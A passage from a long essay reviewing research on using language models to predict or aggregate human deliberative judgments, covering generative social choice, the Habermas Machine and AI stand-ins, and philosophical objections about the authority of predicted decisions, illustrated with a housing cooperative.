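In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict considered judgments without simulating any discussion. Careful judgments take too long to collect in large numbers, but quick ones are easy to gather, so the researchers hoped to use many quick judgments and a few slow ones to predict what a person would conclude after thinking. They believed that AI systems that imitate human decisions are promising only if they imitate the careful ones. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a web page by Ought, the research group that worked with Evans, relates the project to a longer-term plan to train fast systems to predict human judgments made with more and more help.

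Volunteers estimated the probability that a statement was true. Some statements compared quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. The volunteers answered these within 15 seconds, could revise during the next minute, and then had three more minutes to revise again. Other statements were claims by American politicians, for which they could search the web and had eight minutes in all. The researchers collected more than 25,000 judgments from over 800 people.

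They then tested how well various algorithms predicted the slow answers. The table gives the average squared error, where 0 is perfect. For the columns headed "few", the researchers removed all but about 3% of the slow judgments from the training data.

| Method | Quantities, all slow judgments | Quantities, few | Politics, all slow judgments | Politics, few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
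| Neural network with a profile of each person | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |

An error of 0.138 corresponds to missing a person's answer by about 37 percentage points, and 0.098 to missing it by about 31. So even the regression was only modestly better than predicting 50% every time. It did not use the wording of the question or any information about who was answering. It required other people's answers to the same question, so it can't be used for a request that nobody has seen yet.

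Evans and colleagues blamed their data. People's slow answers differed less from their quick ones than the researchers had expected, so there was little change to predict. The typical volunteer answered only about five questions of each kind, too few to separate personal differences from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, the algorithms could not learn to tell from a question's wording whether people would find it hard. The researchers also tried language models, but these memorised the small dataset instead of learning from it.

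Large language models have since removed much of that last difficulty, because they can take a new request and roughly predict how people might respond to it. They help less with the shortage of data on each person. Leike's written backgrounds are meant to fill that gap, and a page or two about someone's life may well contain more useful information than five answers about whales and politicians. The poor results from 2018 are only weak evidence against his plan, because those tasks had correct answers, unlike most questions about beehives.

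No laboratory is known to have built Leike's system, though a company could have done so without announcing it. He named one early step, a DeepMind paper in which researchers trained language models on the preferences of different people and combined the results under several rules. The later Habermas Machine, which *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* examines, helps real people with different views find common ground rather than simulating their discussion. Other researchers have built simulations by giving ordinary language models written instructions, without recorded discussions or fine-tuning. These systems are much cheaper to set up, but they have not learned from any real group how its members deliberate.

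### Simulations that advise people

*The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, by the American communication scholars John Rountree and John Gastil, gives instructions that anyone can type into ChatGPT to simulate a deliberation. Rountree and Gastil would not let a simulation decide anything. The user has the model invent ten participants, asks it which perspectives are missing, and then supplies background information. The participants discuss their values in two groups, change groups, propose policies, weigh each one, and rank them. Rountree and Gastil tried a version on mental health in schools. The participants raised a good range of concerns, including privacy and unequal access to care, but took turns far more neatly than real people do.

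Rountree and Gastil see a use for simulation when there is no time to gather people. Oregon held a citizens' assembly on recovery from COVID-19 in the summer of 2020, which was quick by the usual standards, but the disputes it addressed were already well under way. They imagine a health official in New Zealand who prepares for the next pandemic by testing simulations that reflect the country's different communities. When she is warned of a new virus, she adds the details and within minutes has a simulated discussion of matters such as quarantine, travel and vaccination. She spends an hour editing a five-page summary and sends it to the communities concerned. They reply within 72 hours of the warning, and she considers their replies before deciding.

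The official therefore hears from real people before she acts, and they can tell her if the simulated discussion has misjudged what Māori communities would accept. In Leike's version, such a mistake in a routine case would be discovered only if somebody contested the answer or the developer happened to check that case.

Rountree and Gastil doubt that language models can reason properly about morality, and think that letting the models set policy would weaken both citizens' voices and elected representatives. They also point out that people who deliberate tend to gain knowledge and political trust, which they wouldn't gain from a simulation. Yet they would allow simulations in place of advisory minipublics where money is short, and mention local governments, universities and businesses as examples. A housing cooperative would fit on that list. But if its board got a simulated recommendation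 every day, with no members present to defend a different one, it might soon approve them all without much thought, and the officially advisory recommendations would in practice become the decisions.

They ask anyone who runs a simulation to disclose the software, the data, the instructions and the number of runs. The number of runs matters more than it may seem. Suppose the simulated group grants a request in 40% of runs. A manager who favours the request and runs the simulation five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one discussion that ends in approval. If she shows the board only that discussion, it will look like an independent opinion.

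A single recommendation can also hide how divided the participants were. In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe a system that reports the disagreement. They work at the United Nations University, AI Singapore and the University of Pretoria, and designed the system around needs that UN officials had expressed. A language model reads a policy question and proposes a set of people with a stake in it, each with a demographic description and a system of values. Users can supply their own list instead. The choice of people matters a great deal because no later step can add anyone the list left out.

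The simulated people then debate under formal rules. Anyone who objects must quote the argument they object to, and an objection that nobody answers counts as conceded. The software maps which arguments attack which and uses the map to work out which proposals survive. If no agreement emerges, the system reports that as a result, along with the reasons behind each position. The system then assesses every proposal under several value systems, including one based on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

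Mayoral-Macau and colleagues have also tried KITA AI on past policy debates. They blocked web pages published after the decision and had the system try to reproduce the outcome. A language model may reproduce the outcome of a famous debate from its training data, so they also altered the details of past cases to see whether the system's proposals changed accordingly. They give no figures for how often it succeeded. They call KITA AI "a deliberation-support tool, not a decision procedure", and warn users not to treat its output as a public consultation.

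For the cooperative, such a report on the hospital request might show that a deposit satisfies the simulated neighbour who remembers the last noisy subtenant, while nothing satisfies the one who worries about insurance. That would be more useful to the board than just "granted", because the board could then ask the insurer to extend the cover. But an AI system that has to answer the woman before her operation cannot act on a list of disagreements, so a person would have to read the report and decide.

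## The case for prediction inside a process that people still judge

KITA AI's users can ignore its report, or follow it without much thought. Other researchers make human judgement a fixed step of the procedure. A language model drafts proposals and predicts which ones people would accept, and then real people rate, rank or vote on the drafts. Prediction errors should do less damage this way, because people can turn down a poor draft. If a system counts predicted votes instead and misjudges the cooperative's members, they get a beehive they didn't want.

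The approach also suits questions that nobody has reduced to a few options. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the 2016 Brexit referendum as an example of the limit of a fixed ballot. Voters could choose only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, so an arrangement in between could not win, however many people would have preferred it. Virtual democracy has the same limit, since it predicts votes on options that somebody has already listed. A language model can write new options and use what people have said in their own words to guess how they would rate them.

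### Two questions for the language model

Suppose the cooperative asks all 100 members when someone may let their flat to strangers, and each member writes a page. The board wants to read five short statements that together reflect what the members think, rather than all 100 pages. Fish and colleagues call such a set a slate. Each statement has to express a whole view, so that a member can recognise one as her own.

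Their process puts two kinds of question, or queries, to the language model. The discriminative query asks how much person i would agree with statement α:

DISC(i, α) = uᵢ(α)

where uᵢ(α) is the rating that the person would give. The generative query asks for a statement that suits a group S:

GEN(S, r) = the statement α that maximises the r-th highest uᵢ(α) among the members i of S

The number r sets how many people the statement has to please. In a group of 100, with r = 1, the model can write something that delights one member and annoys the other 99. With r = 100, it has to make the least satisfied member as happy as possible, which usually produces something bland. With r = 20, it looks for a view that 20 of the members would share enthusiastically.

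Fish and colleagues first assume that the model answers both queries perfectly, and prove what a process built on those answers would achieve. They then measure how close a real model comes to perfect answers.

### A fair share of the slate

The proof concerns proportional representation. If n people share a slate of k statements, a group of n/k people is large enough to deserve its own statement. With 100 people and five statements, that is a group of 20.

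A slate satisfies balanced justified representation if it is possible to match every person i to a statement ω(i) on the slate, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group S, statement α and threshold θ meet all of these conditions:

- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

Suppose 20 members would all rate some statement α "excellent". Then at least one of them must have a statement on the slate that she rates "excellent" or better. Because α can be any statement, even one nobody has written, the guarantee is much stronger than one about a fixed list. But it is still modest, because it can be met when only one of the 20 has such a statement. Fish and colleagues considered a stricter condition, under which there can be no such group whose members all prefer α to their own statements, and found that sometimes no slate can meet it.

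### Selecting the slate

The process builds the slate one statement at a time.

1. It asks GEN for the statement with the best n/k-th highest rating among everyone who does not yet have a statement, and adds it to the slate.
2. It uses DISC to find the n/k people who like that statement most, and matches them to it.
3. It sets those people aside and starts again with the rest, until the slate has k statements.

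For example, suppose a run has six members and two statements, each of which has to represent three people. Suppose also that only three statements about letting flats are possible, and that the members would rate how well each one captures their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), as follows.

| Statement | Ava | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: members may let their flats freely | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
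| B: only in an emergency, with a deposit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C: never | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

In the first round, the third-highest rating is 5 for A, 4 for B and 4 for C, so A goes on the slate and the process matches Ava, Ben and Cleo to it. Dan, Eve and Finn remain. With only three people left, the third-highest rating is the lowest, which is 0 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C, so C goes on the slate next. Everyone now has a statement they rate 4 or higher.

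The slate gives the board a fair picture of opinion, but someone still has to decide, because the cooperative can't adopt both A and C. The slate also leaves out B, the obvious compromise, which has the highest average rating of the three.

A short proof by contradiction shows that the process always satisfies the guarantee. Suppose a group of at least n/k people had a valid complaint, meaning that they all rate some statement α at θ or more but were all assigned statements they rate below θ. Consider the first member of the group whom the process set aside. Just before that, the whole group was still waiting, so α was available and at least n/k of the people waiting rated it at θ or more. GEN must therefore have returned α or another statement that at least n/k of them rated at θ or more, and the n/k people whom DISC picked out for that statement must all have rated it that highly. The first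 member was one of them, which contradicts the assumption that everyone in the group rates their assigned statement below θ.

### What one wrong prediction does

This proof relies on GEN finding the best statement and DISC picking out the people who really like it. Suppose DISC gets 17 of the 18 ratings in the table right, but predicts that Dan would rate statement A a 6 when he would really rate it a 1.

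A still wins the first round, but the process now matches it to Ava, Ben and Dan, and leaves Cleo waiting with Eve and Finn. The lowest ratings among these three are 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so B completes the slate. Dan, Eve and Finn would all rate C at 4 or more, and none of them rates either statement on the slate above 3. They are half the group, and they have the very complaint that the guarantee was supposed to rule out. The theorem is still true, but one of its assumptions is false here, so it guarantees nothing about this slate, even though the model is right 94% of the time.

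For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend "trust, but verify". The participants would vote on both the slate and one another's statements, and adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a valid complaint. This is a form of ratification, in which the group itself decides whether to accept an outcome that a model has proposed. If Finn had written C as his own opinion, the members' ratings would show that three of them prefer it, and the slate would fail. They could then run the process again or choose a slate from the statements they had actually rated.

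After such a vote, the members no longer depend on the model's accuracy, but this protection covers only the statements they voted on. If nobody had written C, the bad slate would pass. The vote also takes time. With 100 statements from members and five from the model, each member would need about 26 minutes to vote at fifteen seconds per statement.

Larger groups pose a further difficulty because the model has to read what everyone in S has written before it can answer GEN. One prompt can hold the opinions of 100 members but not those of a nation. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model could read the opinions of only 16 of the 100 members at a time, no process could guarantee a fair slate of five, however many queries were made. Somewhat larger batches make a guarantee possible, but the number of queries grows exponentially in the worst case.

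These worst cases are contrived. They need an enormous supply of statements that each please one arbitrary set of people and nobody else. If real opinions have more structure, the model can work from random samples of a size on the order of

k⁴ × (d + log(k/p))

where p is the accepted chance of failure and d, known as the VC dimension, measures how intricate opinions are. It is the size of the largest set of people such that, for every possible subset, some statement pleases that subset and no one else in the set. If opinions vary along three dimensions (say social, fiscal and religious), d is 4. The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so in principle the method could serve a country of any size. But for five statements and a one-in-a-million chance of failure the expression comes to about 12,000 people, before a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. So even this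 more hopeful result asks a great deal of a language model's prompt.

### Checking the predictions

To test how well a real model answers DISC, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion. Participants wrote at length about their views and rated five example statements on the 0 to 6 scale, giving reasons. The researchers then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, everything a participant had written and four of her five ratings, and had it predict the fifth.

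Across 500 such predictions, the average error was 0.93, a little under one step on the scale. The process depends more on the order of the ratings than on their exact values, so the researchers also compared the predictions in pairs. The model put 86.7% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. It got 83.3% right when the two ratings came from different people rating the same statement, which is the comparison that decides who gets matched to that statement. Most mistakes involved ratings only one step apart.

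These are good predictions by the standards of the field, but they probably make the process look slightly better than it is, because it searches many drafts for the one with the highest predicted ratings and so tends to pick drafts that the model overrates.

GEN was harder to build. GPT-4o wrote good compromises for a given group but was poor at finding people who might agree with one another. The researchers therefore had it score every participant on 50 features, grouped them by score with ordinary clustering software, and asked GPT-4o for a statement for each group. DISC then picked the best draft. In tests with random groups of four, the best of four drafts beat all four members' own statements 79% of the time, judged by the lowest rating in the group. But DISC predicted those ratings, and the 100 participants never saw the statements GPT-4o wrote from their answers.

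### The abortion trial

In August 2024 the researchers used the 100 surveys to produce a slate of five statements about abortion policy. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion, but also the view that it should be legal in cases of special hardship and made rarer by other means.

Then 100 different US residents rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100, 54 said that their statement captured their view "exceptionally" and another 30 said "excellently", for the total of 84 that the paper reports. Only one person felt less than "well" represented.

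People rated the statements before being matched to one, so each person's score is for the statement that suited them best, as far as the limit of 20 people allowed. This is a fair way to test a slate, which is supposed to contain something for everyone, but it does not mean that 84% of people liked the slate as a whole. The average rating across all the statements in the survey was only 2.74, between "moderately" and "well".

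For comparison, the researchers simply gave GPT-4o all 100 people's written answers and asked it for five statements. By the same test, 78 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by that slate. A gap of six people in a hundred could well be chance, so the trial gives better evidence that language models can summarise opinion on a bitter subject than it does that the elaborate process is needed. The researchers also looked for valid complaints, which require a group of at least 20 people. The largest group that would have preferred a statement from GPT-4o's slate, in the sense of the guarantee, had five people. The largest such group against GPT-4o's slate had nine. These results are reassuring, but the researchers tested each slate against only five rival statements, while the guarantee covers every statement anyone could write.

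### Guarantees for imperfect answers

In *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) ask how much of the guarantee still holds if the model's answers are only roughly right. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on the slate's total length. If 100 members share 200 words, each controls two words, so a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters. The process determines whether the slate has a few long statements or many short ones.

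They describe the model's errors with four numbers. DISC may miss a person's true rating by up to β in either direction. GEN now has to find the statement with the most supporters at a given rating level ℓ, within a limit of x words, and its answer α* only has to satisfy

supporters of α* at level ℓ − δ ≥ γ × (most supporters that any statement of up to μx words has at level ℓ)

Here γ is the share of the possible supporters that the model wins, and δ is how far their ratings may fall short. The factor μ accounts for GPT-4o's tendency to write less than the word limit allowed, as if it were searching only among shorter statements. Perfect answers have β = δ = 0 and γ = μ = 1.

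Small errors can ruin a simple version of the process. Suppose GEN finds a statement that 20 people would rate at exactly 5, but DISC predicts 4 for each of them. The process then counts no supporters at level 5 and drops the statement. The same error can recur at each lower level until everyone is left with a statement they give the lowest possible rating. Boehmer and colleagues avoid this with a version that needs more queries. It tries every length and, at each level, also requests statements that people would rate higher than the level requires.

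This version provably keeps a weakened guarantee. A valid complaint now needs a group 1/(γμ) times as large as before, and all its members must rate their own statements more than 2β + δ below the threshold. The error β counts twice because DISC can underrate a good statement, which delays it, and can also overrate the statement that a person gets instead. No process that relies on equally inaccurate ratings can guarantee a smaller loss than 2β + δ.

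With invented values of γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.5 for the cooperative, 1/(γμ) is 2.5, so the guarantee for a 40-word statement would protect groups of 50 members instead of 20. If β and δ are both 1 on a seven-step scale, those 50 would have a valid complaint only if they all rated their own statements more than three steps below the threshold. If β is 3, which is still less than the error of five in the prediction about Dan, the gap would have to be more than six steps. That is impossible on a seven-step scale, so the guarantee would rule out nothing.

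The weakened guarantee is useful only to someone who knows β, the largest error the model will make about any person and any statement, and nobody knows it. The average error of 0.93 in the abortion survey is compatible with occasional errors of three steps or more. Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's answers come without guarantees. In their simulations with 60 invented people, however, the process did much better than the theorem guarantees, since the theorem covers the worst possible combination of errors and most combinations are less harmful.

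They also built a working system, PROSE, and ran it on three sets of 80 online drug reviews and on 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It did better than four simpler methods on every set. People's estimated ratings of the statements assigned to them averaged between 3.39 and 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.54 to 3.28 for the other methods.

These ratings all came from a second version of GPT-4o, instructed to reason before answering, rather than from actual reviewers and residents. Its ratings correlated only weakly with those of the GPT-4o version inside PROSE. Boehmer and colleagues rightly present this as a sign that the test was independent. But both versions were supposed to estimate the same people's opinions, so if they often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong. By the second version's ratings, between 5% and 19% of the alternative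 statements that the researchers sampled still gave some group a valid complaint. The researchers intend the system at most to inform decisions, not to make them.

### One statement for the whole group

A slate maps out disagreement. Other systems look for a single statement that the whole group can accept, such as B in the table above. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built an early one at DeepMind. Four or five British participants each wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model wrote 16 drafts of a joint statement. A second model, called a reward model, read each participant's paragraph and predicted how much he or she would agree with each draft. The system combined the predictions into one score per draft,

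W = [(u₁^(1−a) + … + uₙ^(1−a)) / n]^(1/(1−a))

and showed the participants the draft with the highest score. With a = 0 the score is the average rating. As a grows, the least satisfied people count for more, and in the limit only the lowest rating matters. Statement B wins at both extremes, with an average of 3.33 and a lowest rating of 2, while A and C have lower averages and lowest ratings of 0.

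The participants then rated the chosen statements. In a separate test, they preferred the best of these to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. On questions that had divided a group, the system found a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with 40.8% of the time. To check that the system wasn't just writing agreeable prose, the researchers secretly left out some participants' paragraphs. Those participants agreed with the result about half a point less on a seven-point scale, though they thought it just as well written.

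The value of *a* made no reliable difference to how much participants agreed with the results, even though the choice between majority vote and the Borda count changes the cooperative's beehive policy. Perhaps the 16 drafts were too alike for the rule to matter, since they were all written from the same few paragraphs.

The Habermas Machine, presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), also writes drafts and predicts how each participant would rank them, but it gives people much more to do. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the machine uses predicted rankings to run four elections, each among 16 drafts, and the participants then rank the four winners themselves. They criticise the top statement, the machine writes revised versions, and they rank those. Finally, they choose between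 the original winner and the best revision. The whole process takes five people about 15 minutes.

Both the predicted and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares every pair of drafts by majority and has a procedure for when the majorities form a cycle. Near-identical drafts do not split the vote under this method, which is useful when one model writes them all. But it belongs to the family of rules that Kahng and colleagues found vulnerable to errors in predicted rankings. In the Habermas Machine, such an error deprives the group of a good draft, but the participants still choose among the four that survive. They cannot choose any of the 60 drafts that the predictions eliminated. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also points out that the machine infers people's preferences, while some other systems ask for them.

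Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had received some training and the promise of a bonus, so this doesn't prove that the machine would beat a professional. In three sets of groups, 64% to 68% of final choices went to the revised statement. In a further experiment, groups ranked revisions based on their criticisms above revisions that ignored those criticisms, so people weren't just rewarding their own extra effort.

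The predicted election seems to explain much of the statements' popularity. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, by several of the same researchers, reports that it contributed more than any other part of the machine. In Bakker and colleagues' earlier system, choosing drafts by predicted agreement also helped, but on the scale of their regression the benefit was only about a third of the gain from training the writer on well-rated statements.

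Taking part also moved participants' opinions closer together and increased support for the majority position. Opinions did not converge when people only read one another's views. Tessler and colleagues found that bias in the machine did not explain the shifts. Still, by the time participants approve the final statement, their opinions differ somewhat from the ones the machine was given, so their approval is not an independent check on the draft. Their approval also does not show that the statement is true. Bakker and colleagues warn that their system was not trained for factual accuracy, so a group could still approve a sublet that the insurance excludes.

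### Standing in for absent participants

If one of the five members is in hospital, a model could take her place in the discussion. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested this for one step, the written criticism of the first draft, in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. Using records of 1,662 discussions from the Habermas Machine project, they fine-tuned language models to write what a participant would say about the draft, given the question and the participant's earlier written opinion.

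The researchers judge a stand-in mainly by its effect on the final statement. Its criticism need not use the participant's words, as long as the final statement is as good for everyone as it would have been if the participant had written the criticism. One participant had accepted a wealth tax but worried that the rich would leave if it was too severe. The larger fine-tuned model, with 30 billion parameters, made the same point. The smaller one, with a billion, wrote a generic reply saying that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances well.

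When the researchers replaced one or all of the participants' criticisms with text from the fine-tuned models, the final statements scored about as well as before. Models without this training did clearly worse. But the scores came from a model that estimates people's agreement, and another language model did the remaining comparisons, so the participants did not judge these statements themselves. The test with a single stand-in is also easier to pass than it looks, because the mediating machine tends to disregard criticisms that differ from the rest. If an absent member had an unusual objection, a poor stand-in might make no difference because the machine would have disregarded her own criticism too. Jarrett and colleagues intend their models to simulate and improve decision procedures, and do not advocate using them in place of accountable people.

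### What is left for people to decide

The systems in this family all keep people involved, but they differ widely in how much they leave people to judge. In Habermolt, the public website described earlier, agents do even the final ranking, and the Schulze method picks the current winner from their rankings.

| System | Steps that models predict or perform | Steps that people perform |
|---|---|---|
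| Fish and colleagues | Write statements, predict each participant's ratings, select the slate | Write opinions and rate examples; in the trial, other people rate the slate |
| Boehmer and colleagues | The same, and also rate the finished slate | Write the original reviews or comments |
| Bakker and colleagues | Write 16 drafts, predict each participant's agreement, pick one | Write opinions, rate the chosen statements |
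| Tessler and colleagues | Write drafts, predict each participant's ranking, pick the finalists | Write opinions, rank the finalists, criticise the winner, rank revisions, make the final choice |
| Jarrett and colleagues | Write one or all participants' criticisms, as well as the statements | Write opinions and any criticisms not replaced |
| Low and colleagues | Write opinions from interviews, add statements, rank them | Give interviews, correct their agents afterwards |

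In Bakker and colleagues' experiments, people give ratings after the system has chosen, so the ratings measure how well it did but don't change the result. In the Habermas Machine, participants' rankings determine the result, but they can only choose among the machine's drafts. They can give a statement a low rating, but they can't vote to reject all of them. A cooperative that wanted its members to judge the outcome would have to add "none of these" to the ballot and decide what happens if it wins.

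Members would have time to judge the doubtful requests, though not all 50 that arrive each day. If five members spent 15 minutes on one doubtful request a day, each of the 100 would take part four or five times a quarter, for a little over an hour in total. Nightly meetings of twelve would take far longer. But only five of her neighbours would have approved the answer given to the woman waiting for her operation, and the other 95 members would have to accept it as they would accept a committee's decision.

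## The case that a predicted decision has no authority

Most of the problems described so far come from wrong predictions, so better models would reduce them. The fourth position is based on an objection that would remain even if every prediction were right.

Suppose the cooperative had a perfect predictor. It forecasts that the members would vote 65 to 35 to let the woman who is going into hospital rent out her flat, so the system grants her request. The man next door, who would have voted against it, says he doesn't have to put up with a stranger on the other side of his wall, because nobody has voted. After a real vote, he would have had a reason to accept the result even if he thought the majority was wrong. A decision that gives people such a reason has authority. On this view, a predicted verdict has no authority, however accurate it is.

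### A vote that nobody cast

The best-known argument for this view long predates language models. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973) replies to John Rawls, who had argued that people who didn't know their own talents, tastes or ambitions would choose his two principles of justice. Dworkin accepted this for the sake of argument, but asked why it should matter to people who had never made the choice. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", whereas signing a real one is a reason to hold people to it, even if one of them misjudged his own interests.

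He imagines two poker players who find in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw the hand in, and the other refuses because he is about to win. The first can say that the second would have agreed before the game to throw in any hand played with a short deck, but the second never did agree. Only the rule's fairness counts, and if the second player can show that the rule is unfair, the argument fails. In another example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. No court could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

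The man next door can answer the cooperative in the same way. The board can give him the reasons the 65 members would have had for granting the request, such as the woman's illness and the deposit she offers, and Dworkin would say that the forecast adds nothing to them. This seems slightly too strong for a group that lives together. If 65 of his neighbours want something, he should take that into account whether or not they have voted on it, though he can still disagree.

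Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding and has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion, the man's likely consent helps justify giving him one, even if he later converts to a religion that forbids transfusions and condemns the doctor. Unlike in the painting case, the patient would have consented at the time and in the circumstances of the decision. A forecast of how the members would vote tonight resembles the transfusion case, but one based on three-year-old survey answers is closer to the painting case.

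The exception doesn't apply to the man next door. The doctor relies on the patient's own consent, whereas this man would have voted no. He would have to accept the result of a real vote because he accepted the cooperative's voting rules when he joined, but the cooperative didn't hold a vote.

### Permission in advance

Dworkin's essay also provides a basis for a reply. Dworkin says that if a group agrees beforehand on how to settle its disputes, the agreement is a powerful argument for settling them that way when they arise. So the members could vote in spring to let predicted votes decide requests to sublet until the summer meeting. The man next door would then face a real decision by the cooperative. This reply fully answers the argument from hypothetical contracts, because the authority now comes from the spring vote.

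If the members' spring vote could give a prediction authority, it could equally have given authority to a coin toss. This is why the political philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks permission is not enough. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) defends her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, which criticises proposals that let citizens skip public argument and accept what others decide, such as giving minipublics the power to make law. She objects to what she calls blind deference, in which people defer to someone without any reason to expect that person to decide as they would have, had they considered the matter with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly. People can freely choose to defer in this way, but the choice does not make the decisions theirs. Lafont says that if permission and the right to withdraw it were sufficient,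 citizens who put a dictator in charge would live in a democracy as long as they could dismiss him later.

Lafont's reason is that political decisions force people to obey. Researchers can ignore views they have good grounds to think mistaken, but a political majority owes the people it outvotes an explanation that takes their concerns seriously, even if it is sure they are wrong. Only then might those people come to accept the decision, which nobody else can do for them. Her example is a citizen who accepts the gene editing of human embryos only because most people favour it and they are probably right. This citizen doesn't know whether it is permissible because it is harmless or because the benefits outweigh the risks, so she can't tell which of her other beliefs need to change.

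Lafont is writing about human majorities and assemblies, but accurate models do fairly well under her definition of blind deference. A member whose model has predicted her votes correctly for years has good reason to expect it to vote as she would. The majority may still go against her, as it may in a real vote. Robert Goodin's *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* (2020) describes a citizen who defers to the majority because she has read a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gets her her way more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this citizen does not defer blindly. With perfect predictions, a member of the cooperative would get her way exactly as often as with real votes, so prediction would pass Lafont's test whenever voting does.

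The man next door has lost the chance to be heard. At a meeting he could have tried to persuade 16 of the 65 to change sides. Even if a perfect predictor had correctly forecast that his speech would fail, he would never have given it, and nobody would have had to answer it. Lafont wants citizens to have effective and continuing opportunities to shape the content of decisions. The cooperative could come closer to this by letting any member reopen any predicted verdict at the next meeting. It would then be delegating routine work, much as it does to a manager, and Lafont does not object to delegation as such. For a six-week sublet, however, the next meeting could easily come after the subtenant has left.

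### What the losing side can check

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024), which also circulated as *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, makes the case against language models in particular. The two philosophers reviewed projects, including the Brazilian experiment and the abortion trial, that use such models to summarise opinions, combine them, represent individual voters or lead discussions. They note that accuracy is the obvious difficulty with models that represent voters, then set it aside. They also see an attraction in these models, since politicians often represent voters badly and a faithful model could do better with no effort from the citizen.

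Lazar and Manuali reject this use mainly because a democracy has to give the losers grounds to accept defeat. Everyone understands a majority vote, and someone who has watched the count knows that he lost fairly. But if a language model decides the outcome, he can't inspect how it reached the decision, a second run may give a different result, and anyone with enough at stake has an incentive to manipulate the model with planted instructions. Lazar and Manuali think a procedure for settling conflicts of interest must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. They argue that language models don't meet these conditions now and may never meet them.

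This argument holds even if the predictions are perfect, because the man next door cannot know that they are. Virtual democracy partly answers it, since the count is ordinary arithmetic and he can look up his own predicted vote. But he must trust the software about the other 99 members' votes, unless all 100 members confirm their predictions, in which case they have in effect voted.

Lazar and Manuali also doubt that models representing people would bring out hidden information or original proposals as political conflict does. This objection is about accuracy, since a perfect predictor would have to anticipate both. Their other objection would apply even to a perfect predictor. They say that people who leave politics to a model don't develop civic virtue and don't change their minds by meeting those they disagree with.

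They would therefore keep language models out of formal decisions and use them in what they call the informal public sphere, where people find information, form opinions and hold leaders to account. Models could moderate online discussion, reorder news feeds, rewrite official documents in plain language and help citizens find out what others believe. They could also summarise responses to public consultations, once researchers can better measure whether the summaries are faithful. *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* (2025) defends a similar use, in which voters see detailed predictions of an election but still decide it themselves.

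Lazar and Manuali also concede that democratic values matter much more when a state uses force than when a developer sets conversational norms for chatbots. They see little harm in letting models help the public design chatbots. So their objection weakens as the stakes fall, and most of the cooperative's 4,500 requests a quarter have very low stakes. The request about the oxygen machine is an exception, though it arrives in the same queue as requests about dripping taps.

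### What taking part does to the members

Another argument against prediction concerns its effect on people who no longer have to decide. *Politics Cannot be Simulated*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds people who build AI, distinguishes two purposes of civic life. The first, aggregation, is to gather preferences and turn them into decisions. The second, formation, is for citizens to become better at governing themselves by doing it. A predictor that achieved aggregation perfectly would still do nothing for formation, because citizens would not be making the decisions themselves.

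The essay's main example is ancient Athens. Of its 250,000 to 300,000 residents, only about 30,000 men were full citizens. They could attend an Assembly that met about forty times a year and decided on war, taxes and grain imports. A council prepared the agenda. Its 500 members were chosen by lot and served for a year, so most male citizens sat on it at some point. A few professional administrators would have been much quicker. According to the essay, the Athenians wanted the system to produce citizens, an aim it connects with Aristotle's view that people become just by repeatedly doing just acts. The essay also cites Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured America in the 1830s and defended juries on similar grounds. He thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to make mistakes about the law, but valued them because they taught people to take responsibility.

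Cosmos Institute rules out designing an AI system to teach people how to take part in collective decisions, because people learn this only by being jointly responsible for consequences they share. It accepts tools that make taking part easier, such as one that helps neighbours arrange a meeting.

The essay also claims that people who have practised politics judge political questions better, but it supports this with history and philosophy, not measurements. The history is mixed, since the same Athenian Assembly put its own generals to death after the battle of Arginusae. Still, the argument accounts for a harm that the others don't. Even if every prediction was right and a cooperative's members agreed to all of them, the cooperative might be worse off in ten years because its members no longer knew how to run a difficult meeting.

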